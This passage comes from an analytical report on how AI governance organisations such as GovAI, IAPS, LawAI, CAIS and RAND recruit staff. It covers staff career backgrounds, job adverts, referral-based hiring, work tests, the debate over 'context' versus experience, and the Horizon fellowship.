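FSI is a new office staffed by people from defence and intelligence, who add variety to the field as a whole but have much in common with one another. Whether they exchange differing opinions with CAIS's researchers depends on how much the two organisations work together. CAIS funds FSI, but FSI has its own leadership and editorial standards, which protects its independence and may also keep its former officers apart from those researchers.

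It is also unclear whether all the institute's fellows count as AI governance researchers. Harris said that frontier AI gives national security "an extraordinary advantage" and that the fellows could help the government seize it. Protecting AI models from theft, another of the institute's subjects, bears on catastrophic risk, but helping the armed forces use AI well may not. If such work counts as AI governance research, the field now contains many more officers and intelligence analysts than it did at the start of 2026.

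### RAND, CNAS and the older think tanks

The same question arises with institutions that long predate the field and later took up AI governance. The largest is RAND, which has advised the American armed forces since the 1940s. Few people had closer ties to both the early field and the professional world than Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. He had become RAND's president by April 2023, when he testified on AI before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

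Some people from the early field also went to RAND. Lennart Heim, once a GovAI fellow, is now an information scientist there and a professor at its graduate school. Eric Drexler, another GovAI affiliate, is at RAND Europe. Danzig and Hersman also do work for RAND. All four come from GovAI's own circle, so they are a poor sample of RAND's staff, but they show that both recruits from the field and former Pentagon leaders work for RAND, which neither group founded.

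The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, has Chris Painter as an adjunct senior fellow. Painter is president of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. He previously held a fellowship at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to CNAS's *Chris Painter*. An adjunct post gives a think tank someone to consult on a technical subject at little cost, and gives the adjunct a place in Washington's defence debates.

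Established think tanks can change who works in the field even if no AI governance group changes how it hires. When a RAND analyst who once studied missiles starts studying advanced AI, the field gains a security professional without anyone advertising a job or changing employers. The field after 2022 would look considerably more professional, and more changed from before, if RAND and CNAS were included. Comparisons over time are fair only if they include such institutions at both dates or at neither.

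### Lawyers as researchers and as staff counsel

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) grew out of an earlier research project rather than starting with the recruitment of practising lawyers. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched that project, the Legal Priorities Project, after they met at Harvard Law School in 2019. They wanted to find out which areas of legal research would do the most good, and looked at subjects including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions. Comparing causes by their likely impact is the characteristic method of effective altruism. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, they became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of their time, and saw little rigorous work on it. The project became a specialised legal think tank by changing its subject, and it kept several of the people who had started it.

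LawAI's leaders come more from law schools than from law firms. Winter, the director, is an assistant professor at Cambridge. Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research, graduated from Harvard Law School in 2019 and then did legal and policy research at OpenAI, according to LawAI's profile *Cullen O'Keefe*. But he had helped launch the Legal Priorities Project while still new to the profession, so his time at OpenAI was part of a career that began in the field. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy, also studied at Harvard and clerked for a federal appeals judge.

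Spencer Amdur is the clearest example of a recruit from legal practice. He worked as a litigator for the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Department of Justice, according to LawAI's profile *Spencer Amdur*, and is now a senior research scholar at the institute. LawAI's advert *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)* describes the posts as one-year visiting roles and offers senior scholars between $120,000 and $154,000. A visiting post makes it easier for a litigator to try the field and return to practice, but it also means that such recruits can come and go while the founders stay and decide what to study. Amdur went to Yale Law School, so LawAI gained experience of the courts without recruiting far outside the elite universities that the early field drew from.

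Lawyers elsewhere do quite different jobs. Renan Araujo directs programmes at IAPS and previously led its work on international governance. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Renan Araujo*, he is a lawyer with a further degree in criminal justice policy and co-founded an organisation to train others. Matteo Pistillo, a lawyer qualified in New York and the European Union, researches policy at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Lawfare's profile *Matteo Pistillo* notes that he began his AI work at Stanford. Neither profile mentions years in a law firm or a ministry, so Araujo and Pistillo may have trained as lawyers without being experienced professionals in the sense used here.

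GovAI's general counsel does ordinary commercial legal work, covering visas, tax, lobbying rules and contracts in two countries. Any international charity would need this work done. GovAI's *General Counsel* gives a salary range of $150,000 to $210,000, well above LawAI's range for a senior researcher. Counting this post with O'Keefe's and Amdur's as "lawyers in AI governance" would mix people who study how law should treat AI with someone who handles an employer's legal compliance.

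### What "industry" means

In AI governance, hiring "from industry" often means hiring from the frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, rather than from banks, manufacturers or ordinary software companies. Many of the frontier companies' safety staff already belonged to the same community as the people in AI governance. METR's founder and several of its researchers, for example, came from frontier companies, so judged by employer alone, METR recruited from industry. But METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. Transformer reports that METR also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, both funders, and of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. Someone who moves to METR from a company's safety team may keep many of the same colleagues, friends and assumptions.

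Painter, METR's president, is a partial exception. The non-profit drew heavily on the safety community, but he had previously worked in business, applying machine learning to medicine and biotechnology, and in government, at the Pentagon.

Four of GovAI's 26 affiliates work at Google DeepMind, including GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier strategy and governance there. Movement between the research groups and the companies has become so common that "industry" and "the field" overlap. Recording O'Keefe or Leung as industry recruits because they once worked at OpenAI would make it look as if the field recruited from a wider range of places than it did.

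In June 2026, CAIS appointed Devin Kim as president, a new post with responsibility for research and strategy. Kim had been an early employee of Elon Musk's xAI, where he built tools and infrastructure for training its Grok models, and before that an engineer at Scale AI. Neither job was in catastrophic risk research. He joined under Dan Hendrycks, who remained executive director, much as Wildeford stayed on at IAPS.

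People from other kinds of business have mostly taken jobs that also exist in those businesses. Zoe Williams managed analytics and product teams, including a large language-technology project, before she came to IAPS, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Zoe Williams*; she now oversees its daily operations. CAIS hired Josué Estrada as chief operating officer, a title he had held at his two previous employers, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, and Salesforce.org, the charitable arm of a software company. He had earlier worked at Gap, DHL and Procter & Gamble, according to CAIS's *Josué Estrada Joins Center for AI Safety as Chief Operating Officer*. CAIS's *Center for AI Safety Names Former Google Executive Phil Lau* (2026) reports that Lau, its new vice president of operations, had led operations for a Google research group concerned with sustainability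 and workplaces. Such hires may change how quickly an organisation grows and how well it spends its money, but they have less occasion to change its views on AI.

### An appointment that failed

CAIS also made an outside appointment that went wrong. It hired John Sherman, a Peabody Award-winning television journalist, as director of public engagement and national spokesperson. CAIS said in its announcement that his job was to make AI risk "a kitchen-table conversation for people across the country". Sherman was new to the field, but he had become alarmed after reading about the danger of human extinction from AI and had started a podcast on it in late 2023. The podcast had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers within 18 months.

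CAIS later dismissed Sherman, and the public account of why is second-hand. In *dirk's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dirk relayed a tweet that CAIS had fired him for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the risk. dirk thought CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign. One commenter replied that the remarks came dangerously close to encouraging violence, but dirk disagreed. Another wrote that CAIS's statement meant either that it had given in to pressure or that it had not known Sherman would say such things. Other comments indicate that the remarks came from his podcast, in which case CAIS could have heard them before it hired him.

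Whatever the exact reason Sherman failed in the post, he believed in the risk. He and Hendrycks both spoke of it as urgent and a matter of public concern. The dispute was over how a spokesperson may talk about it, and perhaps over what CAIS could risk having associated with its name. Sherman's strong commitment and distinguished career in another profession together produced a style of speech that CAIS would not defend. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* mentions that by late 2025 he was running his own media organisation, the AI Risk Network.

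In June 2026, CAIS filled a similar post with Rochelle Nadhiri, who had been head of communications at Robinhood, a share-trading company, and had managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. CAIS's *Center for AI Safety Names Former Robinhood and Meta Executive Rochelle Nadhiri* (2026) emphasises her two decades of experience and mentions no earlier involvement with AI risk. She and Sherman were both outsiders, but they would have taken CAIS's public communications in nearly opposite directions. CAIS may have wanted a more cautious spokesperson after Sherman, or a manager for a department that had grown.

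### Posts by earlier career

The table below groups 33 of the people named above by post and earlier career. It leaves out Sherman and Ee, who have left, and all fellows, affiliates and adjuncts. Each person appears once, under the longest earlier career whose length is given in their biography, or under the most recent if the biography gives no lengths. A few, such as Winter and Toner, were in the field before 2022.

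| Earlier career | Leadership, operations and communications | Policy | Research | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or armed forces | Marron (IAPS); Harris, Pelter (FSI); Painter (METR) | Nolan (IAPS) | Hersman (GovAI); Covino, Bearman (IAPS) | – |
| Universities, think tanks and other non-profits | Winter (LawAI); Malandrino (FSI) | Whittlestone (CLTR) | Rosen, Yap, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways (IAPS); Frank (FSI) | Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Toner (GovAI) |
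| Law | Araujo (IAPS) | Arnold (LawAI) | Amdur (LawAI); Pistillo (Apollo Research) | – |
| Frontier AI companies | Kim (CAIS) | – | O'Keefe (LawAI) | – |
| Other business and philanthropy | Williams (IAPS); Estrada, Lau, Nadhiri (CAIS) | – | – | McCauley (GovAI) |
| AI safety and governance fellowships | – | – | O'Brien, Wehner (IAPS) | – |

Eight of the 33 came from government or the armed forces, and five of those eight lead an organisation, manage it or direct its policy work. That fits the expectation that professionals would arrive first where contacts matter most. Advocacy groups seem to have reasoned the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for example, gave its government affairs post to a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to ARI's *Our Team*. But three of the eight do research, so former officials are far from confined to jobs that depend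 on contacts.

Seven of the eight hires from government, all except Bearman, had worked for the American federal government, at least partly on defence, foreign policy, cybersecurity or the control of sensitive technology. Nobody in the table came from an agency that regulates medicines, aviation, banks or workplaces, though AI governance researchers study how to license and inspect dangerous products, among other questions. Officials from such agencies may well work in the field without an announcement, but the named appointments suggest that it recruited mainly national security specialists rather than government officials in general.

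The business row is just as lopsided. Four of its five people manage operations or communications, the fifth, McCauley, sits on a board, and none does research. So far, people with business experience have mainly helped run these organisations. The two who brought a technical or policy background from companies, Kim and O'Keefe, came from firms that build frontier AI.

Classifying a few people differently would change the overall pattern. Rosen appears under universities and think tanks because her last post was at Just Security, but she could equally appear under government. Painter appears under government because of a fellowship of unstated length, which counts the same as Pelter's nearly twenty years in federal service.

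The table's largest gap is in the lower ranks. It omits GovAI's 15 research scholars because the staff page does not give their earlier careers. Without them, the table has a Blau index of 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.83 for six groups, which suggests a varied field. If all 15 had come through the field's own fellowships, though some surely did not, the last row would grow from two people to 17 and become the largest group, ahead of universities and think tanks with 12. The index would still be 0.76. A score of 0.76 is therefore compatible both with a field that recruits mostly from established institutions and with one whose largest source is still its own training programmes.

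Departures distort the table in the other direction if experienced people leave sooner than others. Ee's departure is known only because he updated a biography, and Sherman's because people argued about it. A former official who came for a year and returned to a law firm or a ministry would usually leave no public record beyond an old web page. Without departure dates, nobody can tell whether professionals stay in the field.

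Influence is also hard to judge from a job title. Marron holds the highest post at IAPS and Hersman a mid-level one at GovAI, but a director can spend her time on budgets and hiring, while a research scholar with Hersman's reputation can change what her colleagues consider worth studying. Evidence of influence would have to come from the work itself, for example by comparing research agendas before and after someone arrived.

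Covino's biography lists his jobs in cybersecurity and then his fellowship at IAPS, but doesn't show whether he first became worried about AI during the fellowship or ten years before it. Nolan's commitment to her employer's mission could mean that she thinks catastrophe is likely, or only that she thinks governments should prepare for it. Sherman is the only experienced recruit whose announcement includes when and how he became concerned.

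## Job adverts and interviews: what employers want and how they choose

Job adverts and interviews with hiring managers come closer than biographies to explaining why an employer chose someone, because employers use them to describe what they are looking for. Both can mislead, since an advert is partly meant to attract applicants, and a manager explaining a past decision may describe the criteria she intended to use rather than the ones she used.

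### What employers said they needed

*Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) gives the fullest public account of what employers wanted early in the period. Sam Clarke interviewed "a small number of people" who were hiring for research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies, but does not say how many, although a reader asked. The results were published in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, which is one of the employers discussed, advised on the research.

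All the employers wanted people for policy development, which means working out what a government or an AI company should do, in enough detail for someone to do it. Clarke attributes the shortage of such people to the unusual combination of skills required: judging whether a policy would do good overall, and knowing which office would carry it out and under what legal authority. Young researchers in the early field had plenty of practice at judging policies, but former officials were more likely to know the offices. Employers still did not think they needed former officials, and Clarke describes experience in or near the institution concerned as "very helpful, though not strictly necessary".

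Interviewees also said that some junior researchers knew too few facts about how governments make policy and were too comfortable with abstractions. A commenter who worked in policy had noticed a similar problem when judging a contest on AI regulation, where entrants had not considered whether the organisations they wanted to regulate could understand the rules or comply with them. Interviewees added that appearing mature and professional helped for certain jobs inside companies and political institutions.

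Demand differed by type of employer. GovAI and Rethink Priorities wanted researchers who could run a research agenda with little supervision. Think tanks and AI companies also wanted people who could build consensus and manage relations with the people who would have to carry out a policy. This supports the expectation that professionals would be most useful in policy engagement, though the evidence comes from very few interviews.

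Three years later, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed what people in the field had written about hiring since about 2023. Its author had been in AI safety for only four months and asked more experienced people to comment on the draft. The review still treats Clarke's post as the most comprehensive public source on governance. It adds that newer, unpublished data suggest a need for "experienced political operators" and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

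That description fits the appointments of Marron and Nolan at IAPS well. However, the review does not describe the sample behind the unpublished data or name the employers, so the claim is hard to assess. Its author is less certain about governance than about any other area the review covers, and puts hiring needs at governance organisations first in a list of subjects on which others should publish more.

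GovAI gave a more specific list in late 2026, naming operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the most sought-after people in the field. People can learn all of these jobs in other fields. The list comes from a notice for a fellowship that trains people for such jobs, so GovAI had a reason to emphasise them.

### What adverts require and what they prefer

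The older Washington institutions tend to set a minimum number of years of experience. CSET requires its senior fellows to have at least five years of public service in senior roles or ten years of increasingly responsible work in the private sector. Its research fellows need three years in research and policy analysis. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists six or more years in think tanks, government, academia or industry among the "must-haves" for the manager of its AI safety policy work.

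IAPS also used to mention years of experience when hiring. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* summarised vacancies open in mid-2025, including several at IAPS, his own institute. The ideal researcher on its Frontier Security team had at least one year of experience in research, policy or technical work, and the ideal senior researcher had five. Research managers needed about six. IAPS's *Senior Researcher* advert, for the International Strategy team, likewise said that the most competitive applicants would have five or more years in a related role.

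Summaries of this kind can make a job's requirements look stricter than they were. Wildeford described an associate fellowship at CNAS, the defence think tank, as a job for someone with three to five years' experience. CNAS's *Associate Fellow* advert lists that experience as preferred and a master's degree as required.

Both IAPS teams advertised again in 2026, without a minimum. In the spring advert, *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, IAPS gave priority to researchers with "significant potential and strong alignment with the team's priorities". Those priorities may be research topics rather than a moral outlook. For every post, IAPS strongly valued knowledge of AI governance, including who the main actors are. A strong background in foreign policy was "not essential", even for the team's leader. IAPS counted supervising fellows on a programme for people moving into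 AI policy as management experience, so a candidate could qualify to lead the team without having worked outside the field.

IAPS was more explicit in its September 2026 advert for a *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*. Applicants did not need a national security background, because the team valued fluency in frontier AI governance and technical safety above experience in a particular domain. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House, and Nick Yap, formerly of the Atlantic Council, answered applicants' questions about the work. DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests that people with such careers would look for others like themselves. Rosen and Yap may have done the opposite because the team already had enough security experience but lacked technical knowledge.

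The posts that depend on contacts have different criteria. IAPS's *Policy Director*, an early 2026 advert for the title Nolan now holds, requires a record of dealing with policymakers and familiarity with how Congress and the federal agencies work. Experience in frontier AI policy is "strongly preferred", while service in the executive or legislative branch is only a preference, so Nolan's 14 years in government were more than IAPS had asked for.

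Some employers also look for legal expertise. LawAI wanted its 2026 research scholars to have a legal background and said it might pay more to some candidates, including those with more than a decade in federal agencies. IAPS listed constitutional, administrative, national security and antitrust law as valuable for its *Institutional Resilience Researcher*, who would study how AI could concentrate power. It set no minimum experience and treated the ability to learn a new subject quickly as the most important skill.

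The table compares the experience and knowledge of AI sought in five adverts. It leaves out general qualities such as clear writing. GovAI's research fellowship, discussed below, is its main research post for experienced people.

| Post | Essential or expected | Preferred, valued or typical |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, associate fellow | Master's degree in a relevant subject | Three to five years' work; research on AI security |
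| IAPS, policy director | Experience with policymakers and of leading teams | Frontier AI policy; government service in technology or national security |
| IAPS, frontier security | Rigorous reasoning about catastrophic AI risk; technical fluency or the ability to gain it quickly | Knowledge of defence, intelligence or cyber operations |
| GovAI, research fellow | Excellent research; expertise in a relevant subject; broad familiarity with AI governance | Several years of research or policy work |
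| LawAI, research scholar | Legal background; interest in making AI beneficial and safe | Law degree or equivalent; knowledge of, for example, administrative or liability law |

The two research posts at IAPS and GovAI require an understanding of AI risk or governance, while a long career is useful but not essential. CNAS requires a long career and prefers experience in AI research. A former official new to the subject would therefore meet the written criteria more easily at CNAS, and a former GovAI fellow would meet them more easily at IAPS. Five adverts are too few to establish a general rule.

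In July 2025, GovAI's *Research Fellow* advert required applicants to explain compellingly how the job would help them "have a large impact". The 2026 advert for the same post instead required a research proposal with a well-reasoned path to impact. The earlier requirement resembles the career planning that effective altruists encourage, while a university or an ordinary think tank might set the later one. Both adverts required broad familiarity with the field and an interest in GovAI's mission. For the junior post, advertised in *Research Scholar*, GovAI describes graduate degrees or relevant professional experience as typical but considers applicants at any stage.

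### Two rounds of interviews in 2026

Adverts do not show how employers choose among applicants. The most detailed evidence on that comes from two rounds of interviews published in 2026. The two people who published them were trying to move into AI safety themselves, one from business operations and one from technology management.

The earlier round of interviews was about "generalists", the interviewers' term for people who run operations, build organisations or manage research. They approached about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. They count eight interviews, made up of seven conversations and one written answer. Two of the conversations were with the same person, so the interviews appear to cover seven people, mostly senior staff in governance and in organisations that recruit and train people for the field. None of the questions was specifically about researchers, and the interviewers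 had expected to find that outsiders struggled to get in.

Four participants named personal connections as the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. They said motivated juniors were plentiful, but people with experience of how businesses and governments work were scarce. One participant, from a small research organisation, disagreed that there was much of a shortage. That organisation had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral. The interviewers point out that such a hire helps one employer, but people without the connection still can't get hired that way.

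The later round added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with organisation leaders or recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, and some for more than 30, in government, law, technology, health care and other fields. Thirteen people with the same average experience called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Seven could no longer justify putting more time or money into it, and five had started their own projects instead.

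These accounts help show what happens to applicants but are much less useful for estimating how often it happens. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the earlier article, which was about how hard it is to get in, and people who had moved easily had less reason to reply. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found a job from those still looking. A 2023 survey of 91 people seeking work in effective altruist organisations has a similar weakness, because it circulated mainly in groups for job seekers. Eleven respondents named their age as a barrier, but only about 3% had worked for 20 years or more.

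The later interviews are relevant to the earlier question of whether organisations hired more officials partly because more were available. Five interviewees linked professionals' growing interest to public discussion of AI risk and to recent upheaval in government, non-profits and large technology companies, which had put experienced people out of work. Supply therefore probably grew, although not everyone in the field welcomed it. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

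### From referral to offer

A *closed hiring round* is recruitment through referrals, with no public advert. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), a post by a blogger who writes about building up the AI safety field, suggests that 30–50% of paid roles "in the movement" never go through an open round. The figure is an impression, and besides closed rounds it also includes volunteers who become employees, people who turn a small contract into a job and people who raise money for their own projects.

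Conor Barnes, commenting on the post, had the same impression but thought the share depended heavily on seniority. He estimated that more than 80% of senior hires were made without a public advert, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Using 80% and 20%, the overall unadvertised share would be between 30% and 50% if senior hires made up between one sixth and one half of the total, so the two estimates are compatible. They are not independent, since Barnes was replying to gergo, and neither is based on a count. Both also cover a wider movement than AI governance. But if Barnes is roughly right, public adverts are least informative about the senior appointments that matter most for professionalization.

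Firmer evidence that such rounds exist comes from IAPS, which labelled its September 2026 search for up to two frontier security researchers a "closed hiring round" and asked readers to pass the notice to strong candidates but not to post it publicly. For fairness, IAPS also forbade applicants to request meetings with the staff making the choice, and it promised a structured interview. Those rules protect applicants from favouritism, but they don't help a qualified official who never hears of the job.

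Other employers combine referrals with open adverts. LawAI pays $5,000 to eligible people who refer a successful candidate. GovAI recently advertised for a manager who might expand its "referral pipeline" and test a programme for senior visitors, so referrals could also become a way to find outsiders. Who gets referred depends largely on whom the existing staff know, and a team of former fellows will mostly know other fellows.

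A recommendation from a trusted colleague saves employers many hours of vetting, which gives them a practical reason to rely on people they know. GovAI wrote in its August 2025 *Hiring Manager* advert that its seasonal fellowships attract thousands or tens of thousands of applications, and that it usually runs three or four searches at once and lacks the capacity to vet everyone. One employer in the later interviews received 670 applications for a single post. Artificial intelligence has made the problem worse by making applications easier to write, and some candidates could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

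Accounts of how long an employer spends on each application at the first screen range from 30 seconds to about five minutes. In that time a reader can recognise a GovAI fellowship, but may not know what a deputy director in a British ministry does. Three organisations in the later interviews said they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field, and nine applicants did not know which of their own credentials mattered.

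Some employers have made this stage more systematic. GovAI added an abstract reasoning assessment to its research fellow selection in 2026. Before any test of legal work, LawAI holds a 15-minute conversation about the applicant's "perspective on AI development" and its implications for society, law and policy. The conversation could test knowledge, interest or agreement, and LawAI does not explain how it scores the answers.

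The next step is usually a work test, in which candidates do a sample of the job to a deadline. LawAI's takes about two hours. GovAI pays candidates to do one or two, and those who get that far also write a detailed plan for their first two years of research. IAPS's 2026 searches included either a written task or a skills assessment. In the earlier interviews, employers nearly agreed on work tests for operations jobs, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

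Work tests don't always favour experienced outsiders, though they should help them by making results count for more than the vocabulary of a CV. One organisation found that people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly, while a candidate with a less obvious background did best. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. One applicant's test focused on a different skill from the one in the job description. GovAI's two-year plan is a fair test for a research job, but it is easier to write for someone who already knows which questions people in the field consider open.

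Some employers add a trial lasting a day or even a week. A friend told gergo about an established organisation that flew its two best candidates to its office to work alongside the staff for a week, partly to see how they got along. A senior professional in the 2026 interviews described an unusually slow hiring process for a job managing a small team, with eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of tests and a trial. A student can often manage this more easily than a civil servant with a full-time job and children.

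The contract itself may work as a longer trial. Like LawAI's one-year posts, those on IAPS's Frontier Security team were temporary at first, but could become permanent. An official who took one would be giving up a secure job. In 2023 Successif, a charity that advises mid-career and senior people on moving into work it considers high-impact, listed fears of a pay cut and of losing autonomy in a more junior role among the common obstacles to such a move. The list drew on 102 people it had advised, 38 of whom had expressed an interest in AI safety.

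Finally, employers judge whether the candidate fits. gergo lists questions that hiring managers ask themselves, including whether the candidate worries about catastrophic risks, has thought deeply about when advanced AI might arrive, and would suit the culture. In the later interviews, five people on the employers' side described screening for values by asking candidates which events they had attended, which programmes they had completed or which terms they knew. An outsider who shared all the relevant concerns could still answer these questions badly.

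Candidates can be selected for their outlook well before they apply. In 2023, Successif asked readers to refer people who had at least five years' experience, were "proto-aligned" and had a "proto-understanding" of existential risks, meaning they already partly shared the charity's view. An adviser with limited time has good reason to start with such people, but an employer who then recruits through the charity receives experienced candidates already chosen partly for their outlook.

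### The argument for context

Experienced newcomers may lack what gergo calls "context". This includes knowing what the organisations do and why, having volunteered or met people at conferences, and recognising terms such as "x-risk" (existential risk). It also includes knowing the field's familiar books and thinkers, and the history of AI safety and effective altruism, including the collapse of FTX. One skilled professional couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy had immediately rejected their application to be chief of staff. After attending an effective altruism conference, they told gergo, "Oh, I get it now."

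For senior jobs that need a lot of context and shared values, gergo expects managers to choose a less experienced insider over an experienced newcomer, because they do not want to spend time arguing about which AI risks matter most. The post adds that managers will expect older people to be harder to persuade. It lists being able to guide a younger person in "the right direction" as an advantage of hiring juniors.

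This is a prediction by gergo, who had talked to dozens of frustrated applicants, and not a finding about whom employers chose. Among the named appointments, Marron and Nolan are clear exceptions, since both got senior posts. The argument also varies by type of work. It expects context to matter most in leadership, fundraising within the community and broad questions of strategy, and less in operations, communications and specialised subjects such as computing hardware policy. If so, outsiders would most easily get jobs that have the least influence on an organisation's views.

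Employers can reasonably want candidates to share some of their views. A small organisation set up to reduce catastrophic risk cannot debate whether the risk exists every time it plans a project. David Kristoffersson, who hired for a small AI safety and governance group and had deliberately looked beyond insiders, made the case in a comment on the post. He required candidates to want to make a difference, take AI risk seriously and accept fairly short timelines, meaning that very capable AI could arrive soon. He did not care whether they knew the community's language, people or events. He warned that his approach might be unusual.

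A grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argued that it was usually better to hire a young person and give them time to learn, because experienced outsiders do not always turn out well and values and initiative don't depend on age. The grantmaker had also entered grantmaking early in their career. Based on anecdotal evidence, the review describes the market for senior operations jobs as one of "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

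The opposing argument is that context is much easier to acquire than experience. Several participants in the earlier interviews thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, while judgement, contacts and knowledge of institutions take years. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions. That person learned what was necessary within weeks and made the organisation work much better.

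In 2023, Clarke had similarly concluded that junior researchers tended to overrate context, which many employers weighted less than other skills because it was easy to learn. Clarke and gergo use the word differently, so this does not flatly contradict gergo's view. Clarke means knowing who is working on what and why. gergo also includes the concepts, history and culture behind those projects, and treats value alignment as a closely related quality that candidates must also signal.

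How long learning takes also depends on the job. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving a personal view, pointed out that a former investor who wanted to make grants would need to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies, and that learning these could take much longer than learning the main ideas. Participants in the earlier interviews also disagreed about research managers. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to the research, while another thought a few weeks of learning would be enough. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that a newcomer could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring.

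The case for hiring the experienced newcomer seems stronger for policy engagement, because a director can explain an institute's view of AI risk to a former congressional aide much faster than a recent graduate can build ten years of contacts in Congress. But this only shows that testing vocabulary is a poor way to choose candidates. An employer like Kristoffersson would happily explain the terms and wants to know whether the candidate agrees with the ideas, since a person may quickly understand an argument for short timelines and still reject it years later.

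Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, said he had often encountered the assumption in effective altruism that older people are closed-minded, and he also alleged political bias. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and worked for Successif, said this did not match his experience and that he had found people receptive. He conceded that organisations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very like their founders. If experienced people more often have settled opinions, a manager who avoids candidates who seem hard to persuade could end up with a young staff even without being prejudiced against older people.

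### New careers, the same outlook

Hiring from a wider range of careers can either reduce or increase agreement among staff. Suppose an office has 20 staff, all with research backgrounds, and 18 of them think AI catastrophe is likely enough to be a priority. Ten leave, including nine of the 18, and are replaced by former officials, a group in which only three in ten share the view. If the new staff are typical of that group, 12 of the 20 now hold the view, and agreement falls from 90% to 60%. If the employer hires only officials who share it, 19 do, and agreement rises to 95%. In both cases, half the staff now come from government and the Blau index for careers rises from zero to 0.50.

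No employer described here is known to apply such a strict rule. People who are concerned about catastrophe may still disagree about whether to license AI developers, how far to cooperate with China and which party to vote for. The range of opinion narrows further when an employer also requires candidates to share a particular forecast. Kristoffersson's condition about timelines, for instance, excludes candidates who think that AI could be catastrophic but not for many decades.

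Dropping the test for commitment might change less than its critics hope. Some employers in the earlier interviews thought the test was largely unnecessary, because people who accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects have already shown commitment. On this view, officials who think the risk is exaggerated rarely apply. The people hired could then have varied careers but similar opinions, even if no manager asked about values.

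An organisation can use professionals without asking them to share its views. LeahC, who commented on gergo's post, connects organisations that need help on a policy campaign with lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience, often for a single project. The organisation gets skills and contacts it lacks, and the lobbyist doesn't have to adapt to an unfamiliar culture. But someone hired for one project has little say in what the organisation studies next, so their different views may never affect its research.

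Separating the effect of employers' choices from the effect of who applies would require knowing the opinions of rejected candidates as well as those of the people hired. Employers may have some of these opinions in their interview notes, but they have little reason to publish them, and candidates who want the job have some reason to sound more convinced than they are.

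## Fellowship cohorts as a route for people from other careers

A fellowship pays someone from another career to work on AI policy for a few months or years, often with training at the start and help finding a job at the end. Employers can see a newcomer's work before making an offer, and the newcomer gains the contacts and vocabulary that employers look for. Some fellowships publish applicant numbers and lists of fellows, which makes them easier to study than closed hiring rounds.

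### How Horizon trains and places its fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, pays people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, helped recruit CSET's first staff in 2019. According to *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with him in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, many people who knew the technology well had no policy experience and seemed risky to hire. CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, so at least one large employer favoured policy experience well before 2022. Zwetsloot started Horizon partly to help the technologists whom employers passed over.

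Horizon's fellows mostly make the opposite move from former officials such as Marron and Nolan, since they know a technology and have to learn how government works. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advert on an effective altruism website, puts attitude, ability and knowledge above formal credentials. Candidates can show their expertise through a job, research, coursework or "deep self-study", and need no policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors, but the advert does not say how many came from each profession. The fellowship has separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Recent graduates can join a junior version of the think tank track, so not every fellow is an experienced professional.

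Horizon fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), the training for the 2027 cohort runs from January to March, can be done alongside a job, and covers how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing. An engineer can therefore finish it before resigning. Fellows and possible hosts then interview each other, and once a fellow and a host agree, Horizon funds a full-time placement of up to two years. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the reverse.

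In 2023 most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows had $70,000. For the 2026 cohort it offered the equivalent of $113,000 and $75,000 a year, plus help with health care costs. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, reports more than 50 placements at hosts including the State Department, the Senate and the Brookings Institution. At the time, every fellow had found a host, and everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in policy or public service. A Horizon job advert from about 2026, reposted by MisuJob, lists more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows for 2026. By then, the share of alumni who had stayed in policy or public service had fallen from all of them to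 "a large majority".

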